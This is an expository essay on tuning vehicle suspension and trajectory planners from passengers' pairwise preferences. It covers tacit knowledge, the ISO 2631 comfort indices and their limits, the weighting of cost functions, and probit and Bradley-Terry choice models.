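# Learning objectives that people can judge but not write down: tuning for perceived driving comfort

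## Goals that people can judge but not state

Preference-based tuning adjusts a machine towards a goal that a person can recognise but cannot write down as a formula. Engineers use it when the quality they want depends largely on someone's perception, such as how a car ride feels to a passenger. They show a person two results at a time and ask which is better, instead of measuring the quality, and an algorithm uses the answers to choose what to try next.

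Suppose an engineer is setting up a car's dampers, the parts of the suspension that stop the body from bouncing on its springs. She can change two numbers, one for how strongly the front dampers resist movement and one for the rear. She drives a passenger over a bump, changes the numbers, and drives over it again at the same speed. The passenger says the second ride was better. If she asks why, he may say that the first one felt floaty, or he may shrug. Neither reply is enough for her to work out how to set the rear dampers. But his preference is still useful, and she can collect more preferences like it. In this example, the passenger is the *judge*, the two numbers are the *settings*, and his preference between the two rides is a *pairwise comparison*.

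The same problem arises in an automated car's *trajectory planner*, which computes the car's path and speed. In *Sequential Preference-Based Optimization*, Dewancker, Bauer and McCourt (2018) start from a hypothetical example in which a user rides with two configurations of a planner and reports whether one is more, less or equally comfortable. Nobody has to build a single numerical measure of comfort first. They tested their software on synthetic mathematical functions, with a program answering in place of a user.

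Engineers can define many driving goals numerically. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) gives travel time, energy consumption and distance to other vehicles as examples, and contrasts them with passenger comfort, perceived safety and driving style. Comfort does have standard indices, but even the bands in the international standard ISO 2631-1 overlap because they describe subjective perception, as *Scenario-driven optimization of passive vehicle suspensions* (2026) notes.

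### Stating, demonstrating, judging

Saying that someone "knows what a good ride is" can mean that they can state the standard precisely enough for another person to apply it, that they can produce a good ride, or only that they can judge a ride when they get one. People often have one of these abilities without the others.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, gives the standard example of a skill that people can demonstrate but not state. Cyclists keep their balance without being able to say how, even if they believe a mistaken theory of it. Polanyi gives the correct rule, which is to recover from a tilt by steering into a curve on that side, with a radius proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of the tilt, but nobody learns to cycle by memorising it. Conversely, someone who has memorised a driving manual but never sat in a car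 can state many of the rules without being able to drive.

The passenger in the damper example can only judge the ride. He has no formula for what he wants, and he cannot demonstrate it because a person cannot damp a wheel by hand. The only way to produce a well-damped ride is to find the right settings, which is the problem he was brought in to help solve.

People can at least demonstrate what they want from a planner, because they drive. Theiner, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles*, recorded 22 laps of a 2.4 km handling track by advanced drivers told to drive either comfortably or quickly. A passenger who has never held a licence could not have supplied those laps, but could have compared them. Another limitation, which Zhu, Bemporad and Piga (2020) raise in *Preference-based MPC calibration*,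 is that methods that learn from an expert's example cannot improve on the expert. Judging does not have this limit, because a person may well prefer a ride that nobody in the car could have driven.

### Tacit knowledge

Polanyi calls what the cyclist has tacit knowledge. His best-known statement of it, in *The Tacit Dimension*, is that "we can know more than we can tell". His example closest to judging a ride is recognizing a face. Polanyi (1962) points out in *Tacit Knowing* that any description of a person usually fits millions of others, yet we could tell him apart from all of them at a glance. The British police of the time had witnesses assemble a likeness from a file of 550 facial features, but the result was still only one clue among others. The same witness might pick the man out at an identification parade, so he could judge whether this was the man even though he could not describe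 the face adequately or construct it reliably.

Polanyi's explanation is that we attend to a whole by relying on particulars we are not attending to. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers can become unable to play. Polanyi did not discuss passengers, but something similar presumably happens to a passenger who stops noticing the ride and starts monitoring his neck muscles.

He also cites an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary that bears more directly on how far to trust a judge's reasons. They showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects soon began to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but when questioned they identified the wrong ones. Eriksen disputed the finding in 1956 and, by Polanyi's account, confirmed it in 1960. If comfort works like this, a passenger's preference can be sound even when his explanation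 of it is false, which is a reason to ask him which ride was better rather than how to adjust the dampers.

People may eventually be able to state some knowledge that is now tacit. Polanyi grants that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, though he thinks such studies are always incomplete. Someone may yet find a good formula for comfort, but the case for preference-based tuning depends only on nobody having one now.

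Engineers often say that they cannot state a goal when they can state every part of it. *A Human-optimized Model Predictive Control Scheme and Extremum Seeking Parameter Estimator* (2024) describes a controller for wheel slip in electric race cars. Tracking error, overshoot and braking distance are all measurable, but they conflict, and the difficulty lay in deciding how to weigh them and several other aims against each other in one function. Ride comfort presents the same difficulty, but engineers also cannot state some of its parts.

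In the automated-driving test of Zhu and colleagues, the goal could be only partly written down. A simulated car had to keep its lane and overtake a slower vehicle. Mengjia Zhu judged the results using written criteria: hold a steady speed in the lane, leave a reasonable distance when overtaking, avoid aggressive sideways movement for the passengers' sake, keep close to the reference speed, and steer gently. When these conflicted, she chose whatever looked like safer driving in her experience, a judgment the criteria did not spell out. The team tried several times to write a scoring function for the task but did not find a proper one. *C-GLISp* (2021), a follow-up on the same kind of task, calls the criteria mainly qualitative or subjective. In these tests, the judge looked at plots of position, speed and steering on a screen and did not experience the ride.

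In the same 2020 paper, Zhu and colleagues did find a scoring function for a chemical reactor, through trial and error guided by the judge's preferences. An automatic search using that function produced a controller about as good as the one they got from comparisons. So a goal that seems impossible to state can sometimes be stated after enough work. One team's failure to find a formula for overtaking is decent evidence that such a formula is hard to find, but rather weak evidence that none exists.

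### A score that nobody can write down

To get from comparisons to settings, the method needs an assumption that Polanyi never made. Zhu and colleagues put it in its plainest form. Write θ for a set of settings. The judge is supposed to compare settings by means of some score J, where lower is better:

- she prefers θ₁ to θ₂ if J(θ₁) < J(θ₂);
- she finds them equally good if J(θ₁) = J(θ₂);
- she prefers θ₂ to θ₁ if J(θ₁) > J(θ₂).

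They add that the score J is "totally unknown (to the algorithm and to the calibrator as well)", where the calibrator is their judge. Such a score is a *latent objective*.

A passenger's preference for one ride over another does not show that he has scored them both, just as my recognising a friend without knowing how does not show that my mind attaches a number to each face. The assumption that he has a score implies conditions that a real judge might violate. If he prefers ride A to B and B to C, he must prefer A to C, because numbers are ordered that way. His standard must also stay the same during tuning, which *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists among its assumptions. In this simple form, the score depends only on the settings, so a passenger should rank two damper settings the same way before and after lunch. Practical algorithms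 tolerate some contradictions among the answers, but they treat them as errors around a score rather than as evidence that there is no score.

Two other quantities are easy to confuse with the latent objective. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal, such as average acceleration in place of comfort. A *surrogate* is an algorithm's estimate of the latent objective, fitted to the judge's comparisons. Only the surrogate requires a judge, since sensors alone can measure the proxy.

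Cercola, Lomuscio and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized GLISp for sensor-guided human-in-the-loop optimization*, work through the damper case in these terms. They take the latent objective to be some unknown combination of measurable quantities,

f = g(J₁, J₂, …, Jₚ),

where engineers can measure or simulate at least some of the J's but nobody knows g, the rule that combines them. For a simulated car crossing a bump at 30 km/h, the two proxies were the root-mean-square vertical acceleration (a kind of average that gives large values extra weight) and the root-mean-square pitch rate, which is how fast the car's nose tips up and down. The settings were the front and rear damping.

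The judge in that test was a program that answered each comparison using a weighted sum of the two proxies. The search algorithm did not receive the weights. Using a program let the researchers check how close the search came to the best possible settings, which they could not have done with a person. But comfort was a weighted sum of two sensor readings because the researchers had defined it that way, so the experiment could not show whether a human passenger's g is anything like that.

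### Once round the loop

The engineer first chooses a permitted range for each setting. She then tries a few combinations scattered across those ranges and collects comparisons between them, after which the loop can start.

1. The algorithm fits a surrogate to all the comparisons so far.
2. It proposes settings to try. The rule that picks them, the *acquisition function*, weighs settings that look good on the surrogate against regions that no one has tested yet.
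3. The engineer runs the rides under the same conditions.
4. The judge says which was better, or that they were equally good.
5. The algorithm adds the answer to its data, updates the surrogate and proposes again.

With Dewancker and colleagues' software, the cycle takes a few lines of code that find the next pair, get the judge's answer as −1, 0 or 1, and pass it to the model.

Suppose the passenger preferred soft front damping and stiff rear damping to the reverse. The surrogate now scores the first combination better than the second and adjusts its scores for similar combinations. The next proposal might be slightly stiffer at the front. If the passenger likes that less, the surrogate scores the stiffer setting worse. He never rates a ride on a scale or mentions the dampers.

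Versions differ in what the judge compares. GLISp, the algorithm that Zhu and colleagues used, compares each new result with the best one so far, so each comparison needs one new run. They allowed 50 runs, the first 10 at random settings, which gives 49 comparisons. Theiner and colleagues' algorithm chooses two sets of settings each time, so each comparison needs two runs. If a run went badly wrong, Zhu and colleagues would stop it and still take a preference, and if both runs were unstable, the judge could favour the one that had lasted longer. In *C-GLISp*, the judge also says whether the new result is feasible and whether it is satisfactory.

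When the budget runs out, the engineer has settings, but neither she nor the judge can state the standard he used. She also cannot tell how far her settings are from the best ones because, as Theiner and colleagues point out, a real experiment yields only comparisons.

### The weights in a planner

A damper's settings are physical properties of the part, while a planner's are usually weights in a formula. It may seem odd that engineers who have a formula would need a person to judge comfort.

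Theiner and colleagues spell their planner out. It repeatedly computes the best trajectory over the stretch of road ahead by minimising a total cost. Hard limits keep the car on the road and within the grip of its tyres, and the cost decides among the trajectories that remain. For a short step lasting Δt seconds, the cost is

Δt × (1 + w₁·a₊² + w₂·a₋² + w₃·a_lat² + w₄·j_lon² + w₅·j_lat²).

The 1 stands for travel time, a₊ is forward acceleration, a₋ is braking, and a_lat is sideways acceleration. The two j's are lengthwise and sideways *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes. Each w is a weight. With a braking weight of 0.1, braking at 1 m/s² for one second counts as much as an extra 0.1 seconds of travel time, and braking at 2 m/s² for one second counts as much as an extra 0.4 seconds.

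So the formula contains a weight, in seconds, for every kind of discomfort, but no passenger knows his own weights, and neither does the engineer. They are hard to guess. The effect of a weight tends to depend on its order of magnitude, so Theiner and colleagues make each weight a power of ten and adjust the exponent. The weights also interact. A higher weight on braking may make the planner slow down earlier or take a bend differently, and the engineer can find out which only by running the planner. Trying five values of each of the five weights gives 3,125 combinations and more than 4.8 million possible pairs of combinations.

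One set of weights would not suit every passenger. Mo and colleagues use a cost with weights on speed, acceleration and predicted motion sickness, and they keep the weight on collision risk fixed so that passengers cannot change it. They tested it on three invented passengers. "Alice" cares only about speed. "Bob" trades speed against acceleration and sickness at constant rates. "Zoey" likes speed until her sickness reaches a threshold, at which point her score drops sharply. The researchers included Zoey because the planner's cost is smooth, so no choice of weights can reproduce that drop exactly. Comparisons between rides can help find the right weights, but they cannot correct a formula that has the wrong form.

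A planner optimises the objective its designers wrote down, including any errors, even when it differs from what they meant. AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, faces the same problem well beyond cars. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought pairwise comparisons to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to earn a reward. People could then compare examples of the network's behaviour instead of writing the reward themselves.

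## Why measurements do not add up to ride comfort

Engineers have several formulas for turning accelerometer readings into a comfort score, but each score is a proxy for what the passenger feels. They use measurements because asking passengers is slow and the same passenger may answer differently tomorrow, while an accelerometer under the seat is cheap and gives the same reading for the same motion. However, different formulas can rank the same two rides in opposite order, and all of them leave out things that passengers care about.

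### The standard indices

Most of this work starts from ISO 2631-1, the international standard on human exposure to whole-body vibration. People do not feel all vibration equally. A seated person is most sensitive to vertical vibration at roughly 4 to 10 cycles per second, and to horizontal vibration below about 2. The engineer therefore passes the measured acceleration through a filter that reduces the frequencies people feel less, a step known as *frequency weighting*. If a_w(t) is the filtered acceleration and the ride lasts T seconds, the basic index is its root-mean-square (RMS) value:

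RMS = [ (1/T) ∫ a_w(t)² dt ]^(1/2)

For passengers in public transport, the 1997 edition of the standard gives these approximate reactions:

| Weighted RMS acceleration (m/s²) | Likely reaction |
|---|---|
| below 0.315 | not uncomfortable |
| 0.315 to 0.63 | a little uncomfortable |
| 0.5 to 1 | fairly uncomfortable |
| 0.8 to 1.6 | uncomfortable |
| 1.25 to 2.5 | very uncomfortable |
| above 2 | extremely uncomfortable |

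A ride at 0.9 m/s² is therefore both "fairly uncomfortable" and "uncomfortable". The bands are only guidance. The standard is under revision, and DIN's *Mechanical vibration and shock* (2026) lists a March 2026 draft as the successor to the 1997 edition. ISO's summary of that draft, *Mechanical vibration and shock* (2026), describes the annexes on health, comfort and perception as indicating "current opinion". In a companion part for railways, ISO (2001) covers only comparisons of comfort between systems, not absolute levels.

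The second index in the standard is the *vibration dose value* (VDV), which raises the acceleration to the fourth power and does not divide by time:

VDV = [ ∫ a_w(t)⁴ dt ]^(1/4)

The fourth power gives jolts much more influence. The dose is not divided by the duration T, so it also grows slowly as the ride goes on. Doubling the duration of a uniform ride raises the dose by 19%.

Jerk has no single standard index. Some engineers cap its highest value and others add up its square over the ride.

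For motion sickness, the standard uses a different filter, which keeps slow motion of about 0.1 to 0.5 cycles per second, and a *motion sickness dose value*:

MSDV = [ ∫ a_w(t)² dt ]^(1/2)

As a rule of thumb, dividing this value by three gives the percentage of unadapted adults likely to vomit. The rule is for vertical motion, such as a ship's, while a car mostly pushes its passengers forwards, backwards and sideways. To check such predictions, researchers ask people how they feel, often using the Misery Scale (MISC). A score of 0 means no problems and 1 means slight unease. Scores of 2 to 5 cover symptoms such as dizziness and sweating, 6 to 9 run from slight nausea to retching, and 10 is vomiting. Because passengers report these scores themselves, MISC is a human judgement rather than a sensor measurement.

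### Two rides with the same average

Suppose one ride vibrates at a constant magnitude of 0.3 m/s² for 100 seconds. Another is still for 99 seconds and vibrates at a constant 3 m/s² for one second. We ignore the filters to keep the arithmetic simple.

The steady ride has an RMS of 0.3, and so does the ride with the jolt (the square root of 9/100). Both fall just inside the band for "not uncomfortable". The dose value is (0.3⁴ × 100)^(1/4), or about 0.95, for the steady ride and (3⁴ × 1)^(1/4), or 3.0, for the ride with the jolt. The two rides are therefore equal by RMS, but the one with the jolt is more than three times as bad by dose value.

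The right index depends on how uncomfortable passengers find a short jolt compared with a long, mild vibration. The exponent in each formula sets this weighting, so an engineer who picks an index makes a judgement about comfort before any passenger has ridden in the car. Squaring the acceleration makes one second at 3 m/s² count as much as 100 seconds at 0.3 m/s², while raising it to the fourth power makes that second count as much as 10,000 seconds at 0.3 m/s², or nearly three hours.

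The standard does have a way to identify rides like the second one. Engineers call the ratio of the highest peak to the RMS the *crest factor*, and the amendment that ISO (2010) issued to ISO 2631-1 points to additional or alternative methods for occasional large peaks, particularly where the crest factor exceeds 9. The second ride's crest factor is 10. But if the engineer stops recording after 50 seconds, with the jolt already over, the crest factor falls to about 7, below the threshold, and the RMS rises to 0.42, which puts the ride in a less comfortable band. The amendment also notes that the crest factor can rise with measuring time even when the vibration stays the same in character, because a longer recording is more likely to include a large peak.

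### How well the indices predict ratings

The most direct test is in *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* (de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues, 2023). The researchers seated 23 university staff and students in the front half of a Toyota Yaris on a moving platform. With their eyes closed, the participants felt 136 short pushes forwards, backwards, left and right, with peak accelerations from 0.4 to 2 m/s². They rated the discomfort of each push relative to a reference push set at 100. Afterwards, each participant wrote down the numbers they would give to seven labels from "Excellent" to "Terrible", and the researchers used these to put everyone's ratings on a common scale.

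They then measured how much of the variation in each person's ratings each index explained, using adjusted R², where 1 means all of it and 0 means none. Weighted RMS acceleration, from ISO 2631-1, had a median of 0.24, and for a quarter of the participants it explained 1% or less. The shock dose from ISO 2631-5, which is the sixth root of the sum of the peaks' sixth powers, reached 0.61. Models fitted separately to each participant, using peak acceleration, peak jerk, direction and the shape of the push, reached 0.75.

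This is a hard test for the RMS index, which suits continuous vibration better than single pushes. De Winkel's team suspect that the index's filter distorts the relation between discomfort and peak acceleration, their best predictor. This weakness matters for an automated car because braking, pulling away and changing lanes all produce single pushes. The test was easier in another respect, because the researchers fitted each index to each person's ratings separately, and an engineer has no such fit for a new passenger.

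The same filter applies to fore-and-aft and sideways vibration at the seat. But in de Winkel and colleagues' analysis of the labels as ordered categories, 21 of the 23 participants found sideways pushes worse than forward ones.

Jerk had some effect on discomfort for 18 participants, but higher jerk went with less discomfort for 12 of them and more for only 6. The experiment's design partly explains this, because pushes with higher jerk were shorter at the same peak acceleration. A smooth push with peak acceleration A and peak jerk J lasts 2πA/J seconds, so at a peak of 1 m/s², raising the jerk from 4 to 8 m/s³ shortens the push from about 1.6 seconds to 0.8. The participants who felt less discomfort at higher jerk may simply have liked short pushes. Some participants said afterwards that the short duration made the discomfort negligible, while others said that a stronger kick was worse.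 The researchers do not rule out that jerk increases discomfort above 15 m/s³, the highest level they tested.

Published limits on jerk are no more consistent. Xue, Ballo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating comfort-oriented optimization of eco-driving cruising strategy*, collect several:

- 2.94 m/s³ for comfort in passenger cars, from work going back to 1976;
- about 0.6 m/s³ for keeping one's balance on public transport;
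- between 0.3 and 0.9 m/s³ for ride comfort, in a more recent proposal;
- 2.5 m/s³ at high speed and 5 m/s³ at low speed, in the ISO standard for adaptive cruise control.

The highest jerk limit is more than sixteen times the lowest. The limits cover different situations, since a jerk that makes a standing passenger stumble may hardly disturb a seated one. Someone designing a planner who looks up a single value for comfortable jerk will still find all of them.

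### What the motion leaves out

In the experiment with the half Yaris, nobody could see a road and there was no traffic, yet the individual models still left about a quarter of the variation in ratings unexplained. A real ride adds several influences on comfort that an accelerometer cannot measure, and one that it can measure only over time.

RMS also fails to capture how motion sickness builds up over time. The RMS of a uniform ride is the same after ten minutes as after an hour, though a passenger may feel well at the first point and ill at the second. The motion sickness dose does rise, by a factor of about 2.4 in this case, but sickness and unpleasantness do not increase in step. *Motion Comfort Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles* (Aledhari, Rahouti and colleagues, 2023), a review, describes work by Reuten and colleagues (2021) on two earlier experiments, one with real and one with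 virtual motion. Participants sat through 20 to 30 minutes of sickening stimulation in several sessions and rated themselves every 2 to 5 minutes. Unpleasantness generally rose with the symptoms, but it eased for a while when nausea began, which is the step from 5 to 6 on the MISC scale. A passenger may therefore feel slightly better as his score gets worse. Comparing two half-minute rides would miss sickness as well, whoever was judging.

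Following distance is the clearest example of something that affects comfort but that motion sensors don't measure. Suppose two cars are travelling at constant speed, each closing on the car ahead at 2 m/s, one from 40 metres back and the other from 10. Both have zero acceleration and jerk, so both score perfectly on every index above, but at that rate the first would collide in 20 seconds and the second in 5. Elsner (2018) points out in *Optimizing Passenger Comfort in Cost Functions for Trajectory Planning* that a planner may choose short gaps safely because it reacts faster than a person, but that these gaps may still frighten passengers.

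Some evidence from real cars suggests that this matters. In *A Multimodal Sensor Setup for In Situ Comparison of Driving Dynamics*, Devriendt, Sarrazin and colleagues (2025) took 23 people round a test track with an expert driver who drove defensively, normally and aggressively. The passengers turned a dial to show how comfortable they were. In the one braking event plotted in detail, the time to collision dropped, the passenger turned the dial down, and then skin conductance, a sign of stress, rose. During overtaking, passengers tended to report more stress when the time to collision was shorter and the top speed higher. Their responses varied a great deal, though, and the team had so far done only a qualitative analysis. Because speed was also linked to stress, nobody can yet separate its effect from that of the time to collision.

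Passengers who are interviewed about comfort talk about more than acceleration and braking. *How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road?* (Peng, Öztürk and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 27 people aged 61 to 88 after a drive of about 20 minutes around Delft, on a 7 km route with city streets and a stretch of motorway. The passengers believed the car was driving itself, but a driver sat behind a partition, with instructions to brake gently and keep large distances. The passengers watched the road on screens. In the interviews, 16 people talked about the distance to other road users and 10 talked about acceleration and braking. These counts do not measure how much each subject mattered to them. The setting also affected the answers, since 20 people commented on the screens.

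Predictability is harder to isolate. De Winkel's participants said that not knowing when the next push would come was uncomfortable in itself. A study by Li and Chen, which Aledhari and colleagues summarise, gave 20 people a vibrating cushion that signalled what the car was about to do. On average, they anticipated its motion correctly 89% of the time, and the researchers report that motion sickness improved significantly. The cushion did not change the car's path, so if the result holds up, two rides with identical accelerometer readings can differ in how sick they make a passenger.

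The reason for a movement can matter as much as the warning. Peng and colleagues cite an experiment by Carlowitz and colleagues (2024) that tested three rates of braking at pedestrian crossings and junctions. Passengers were more comfortable with gentler braking, but they accepted harder braking when they understood that the car was yielding to a pedestrian who had appeared unexpectedly. So a measured deceleration that is uncomfortable on an empty road may be acceptable, or even reassuring, when someone is in front of the car.

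How much motion passengers tolerate also depends on what they are doing. In a 1984 Swedish railway study cited by de Winkel and colleagues, walking passengers tolerated the least acceleration and jerk, followed by standing passengers and then seated ones. Passengers in an automated car will be sitting, but they may want to read or sleep. Of the 27 people Peng and colleagues asked, 10 were positive about doing something else during a ride and 8 were hesitant or reluctant. For 13 of the 27, it depended on trusting the car. In one set of braking tests, however, passengers who were looking at something else perceived the movement as weaker, but their comfort and their preferences among the braking profiles did not change.

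People also differed from one another in all of these studies. The clearest case is their opposite reactions to jerk, which height, weight, age and sex did not explain. Even for the direction of a push, where the average effect was clear, separate models for each participant had 12 people less comfortable with backward pushes than with forward ones and 6 more comfortable. An engineer also cannot assume that each passenger wants the car to copy their own driving. An index with fixed coefficients describes a typical person, and there was hardly a typical reaction to jerk.

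### Adding the indices together

An engineer can add the dose value to capture jolts that RMS acceleration misses, add following distance because both miss it, and combine all three in a weighted sum. But nine of the 27 passengers in Delft described comfort and discomfort at the same time, typically feeling at ease while something physical bothered them. To give such a ride one score, the engineer has to know how much comfort makes up for a given amount of discomfort.

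Elsner reviewed how trajectory planners handle this. The usual comfort cost is

w₁ ∫ a² dt + w₂ ∫ j² dt,

where a is acceleration and j is jerk. Suppose ride A has an acceleration term of 4 and a jerk term of 10, while ride B has 8 and 2. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.25, the costs are 6.5 and 8.5, so A is better. With w₂ = 1, they are 14 and 10, so B is better. The ranking reverses at w₂ = 0.5. Both measurements were exact throughout, and more accurate sensors would not help anyone choose the weight. The weights even depend on the units. Expressing jerk in g per second instead of m/s³ divides its squared value by about 96.

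The published planners in the review handle weighting differently. One gives no weights. Another, for motorway driving, effectively uses weights of 50 for the gap to the car ahead, 30 for braking distance, 20 for clearance and 10 for acceleration, its only comfort term. The designers of a third, for a converted golf cart, varied the weights in simulation and ranked the results by measured clearance, lane position, speed and curvature. Curvature, the term meant to represent comfort, ended up with a weight of 0.01. Elsner found few reports that had tested such assumptions on real passengers.

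Engineers can put off deciding how much each goal counts. In *Multi-Objective Optimization of a Path-following MPC for Vehicle Guidance*, Gharib, Stenger and colleagues (2021) tuned seven weights in a simulated car's controller against three goals: staying near the centre of the lane, keeping to the speed limit without dawdling, and comfort, measured by mean squared jerk. They looked for the settings that could not do better on one goal without doing worse on another, called the *Pareto front*. This rules out the inferior settings without anyone having to weight the goals, but it leaves a range of settings, from sluggish and smooth to quick and rough, and somebody has to pick one. The front also reflects only the goals used to find it. Gharib and colleagues left out psychological effects because their simulation covered only physical ones.

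An engineer could fit the weights to passengers' ratings by regression, much as de Winkel's team did. But this still requires asking passengers, and the coefficient for jerk would be positive for some passengers and negative for others. She could also ask an expert to write the weights down, but experts who have done so later made choices inconsistent with their own formulas.

In most engineering teams, someone chooses weights that look reasonable, but people are bad at seeing what a set of weights implies. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) examined this problem in the scores that designers write as rewards for reinforcement learning. They devised eight sanity checks, applied them to published research on automated driving, and found flaws in nearly all of the scores they could check.

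One of their checks compares three outcomes: the car completes its trip, crashes on the way, or never leaves its parking space. Most people would prefer completing the trip to staying parked, and staying parked to crashing. Suppose a score gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 100 for a crash. Completing a 1 km trip earns 1,000 points, staying parked earns 0, and crashing halfway earns 500 − 100 = 400, so crashing scores higher than staying parked.

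The designer might then raise the penalty to 5,000, which ranks the outcomes correctly. But the car will face risks rather than certainties, so the next check is to find the crash probability at which driving and staying parked score the same. If p is the chance of completing the trip, the scores are equal when 1,000p − 4,500(1 − p) = 0, so p is about 0.82. The score would therefore favour driving even if nearly one trip in five ended in a crash. No designer would mean to accept that risk, and a few lines of arithmetic are enough to find the mistake. Lowering that threshold to one trip in a million would require a penalty of about a billion points.

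Knox and his colleagues could show that these scores were wrong because everyone roughly agrees how bad a crash is. Comfort has no such reference point. If a designer gives braking twice the weight it deserves, passengers like the ride a little less, but nothing obviously absurd happens that would reveal the mistake.

### Where an index is good enough

The indices are still useful because they are repeatable, while a person's ratings can change with mood. Two laboratories with the same recording should get the same number if they use the same filter. However, De Winkel's team found that an equation in ISO 2631-5 and the example program printed with it gave different values for one coefficient, though the choice hardly affected how well the dose predicted ratings. The indices also take less effort than ratings. Gharib's team could score every simulated lap for jerk without anyone having to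 sit in a car.

Measurements are most useful for ruling out bad rides. Discomfort rose with peak acceleration for 22 of the 23 people in the Delft simulator. For forward pushes, the average limit of "So-so" was about 1.23 m/s², close to the range of 1.08 to 1.47 m/s² that a 1976 survey of public transport gave as probably acceptable. This agreement is decent evidence that the limit is meaningful. An engineer who discards settings that accelerate passengers much harder than this in ordinary driving will rarely reject a ride they would have loved.

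An index can also rank rides well when they differ in little besides what it measures. Xue and colleagues studied an energy-saving way of driving in which an electric car repeatedly accelerates and coasts instead of holding its speed. They first used a driving simulator to identify the jerk levels that people found noticeable, annoying and unbearable, then optimised the driving for energy use and comfort. Testers tried the resulting versions on the simulator, and their comfort ranking matched the optimisation's. The threshold tests used a straight road and a computer at the controls, so testers had little besides jerk to notice. Xue's team accept that thresholds cannot reflect every occupant's feelings, and argue only that sensible ones match what most people prefer.

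An engineer can use an index as a limit or as a target, but it has to be more accurate to serve as a target. Gharib's team used indices both ways in their search for good weights. They set limits by requiring the simulated car to keep its forward acceleration within 2.5 m/s² and its braking within 3.5 m/s². A limit has to be right only about the worst rides, and the engineer can tighten it. These limits look loose, given that the average boundary for "Terrible" in the Delft simulator was about 2.1 m/s², slightly more than anyone there had felt. For their target, they looked for weights that minimized the mean squared jerk over a lap, assuming that zero jerk is ideal. This produces the most comfortable ride only if comfort keeps improving as jerk falls to zero, but 12 of the 23 people in the Delft simulator gave worse ratings as jerk fell.

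## How comparisons become a numerical score

An engineer would learn more from a passenger who rated each ride out of ten than from one who compared rides in pairs. If he rated three rides 3, 4 and 9, she would learn their order, but also that he thinks the third is good in itself and far better than the other two. Comparisons would give her only the order. An answer of "better" or "worse" carries at most one bit of information, while a rating out of ten can carry up to 3.3 bits. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* gives this as the reason tuning from preferences alone may take many experiments.

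### Are comparisons more reliable than ratings?

The usual argument for comparisons is that people find them easier. Zhu and colleagues argue this for engineers judging a controller. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) say that people struggle to give a numerical rating to a movement such as an aggressive driving manoeuvre. Ratings can also drift. A passenger who rates the first ride 8 has only 9 and 10 left if several much better rides follow. If his standards rise during the afternoon, they rise for both rides in a pair, so the comparison may still hold.

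A weakness of comparisons is that the passenger has to remember the other ride. In GLISp, the other ride is the best so far, which may have been a dozen runs ago. The engineer can repeat it, which takes another run, or rely on the passenger's memory.

There is less evidence than one might expect that comparisons are more consistent than ratings. *Active preference learning based on radial basis functions* (Bemporad and Piga, 2019), which introduced GLISp, calls it well known in neuroscience that people choose better between two options than among many. That is a reason to show a passenger two rides rather than ten, but it is not evidence about ratings, because someone rating a single ride is not choosing among many.

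*How to Capture Human Preference* (De Witte, Taets and colleagues, 2025) compares real experts' choices with a cost function that experts wrote. A robot arm pushed a block to a target, and an expert said which of two pushes was better. The written function combined the duration, the final distance from the target and abrupt sideways movement. The experts' choices did not fully agree with it, and agreed better with a function learned from the choices. That comparison favoured the learned function, since it came from the same kind of data. The result is still decent evidence against asking experts for a formula, but not against asking them for ratings.

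The ratings in the Delft simulator cannot have been mostly noise, because the individual models explained most of the variation in them. But each rating was relative to a reference push, so the ratings were partly comparisons. Comparisons also get harder as tuning succeeds, because the remaining candidates resemble each other and the answers become closer to random. A fair test of the two methods would have the same passengers rate and compare the same rides, then repeat both on another day.

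A judge can also compare two options and say how strongly he prefers one, on a scale with fixed ends. *Efficient preference learning with pairwise continuous observations and Gaussian Processes* proposes this method and tests it on synthetic data. The method recovers some of the information in a rating, but the judge has to give a number again.

### From a score to a probability

Judges don't always give the same answer when they compare the same two options again, so most methods add a *choice model*, an assumption about how likely a judge is to pick the option with the better latent score. The earlier formulas used a score J where lower is better. Choice models are easier to read when higher is better, so let u = −J.

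The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the oldest of these models in 1927. It assumes that the judge perceives each score with some random error. He compares u_A + e_A with u_B + e_B, where the two errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. He picks A when

e_B − e_A < u_A − u_B.

The difference between two such errors is also normal, with standard deviation √2·σ. So

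P(A preferred) = Φ( (u_A − u_B) / (√2·σ) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Statisticians call this the *probit* model. When the scores are equal, the judge picks A half the time. When A is ahead by σ he picks it 76% of the time, and when A is ahead by 3σ, 98%.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the main alternative in 1952. In their model each option has a positive strength, and the chance that A wins is its share of the two strengths combined. If we write the strengths as e^(u_A) and e^(u_B), this becomes

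P(A preferred) = e^(u_A) / (e^(u_A) + e^(u_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B))),

which is the *logistic* function of the gap. As Benavoli (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, explains, the same formula follows from Thurstone's reasoning if the errors have a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a longer tail of high values. The derivation is short. Write d for the gap u_A − u_B. A Gumbel error falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). If A's error happens to be x, then A wins when B's error is below x + d, which has probability exp(−e^(−d)·e^(−x)). Averaging over all values of x, and substituting t = e^(−x), gives

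∫₀^∞ exp( −t·(1 + e^(−d)) ) dt = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

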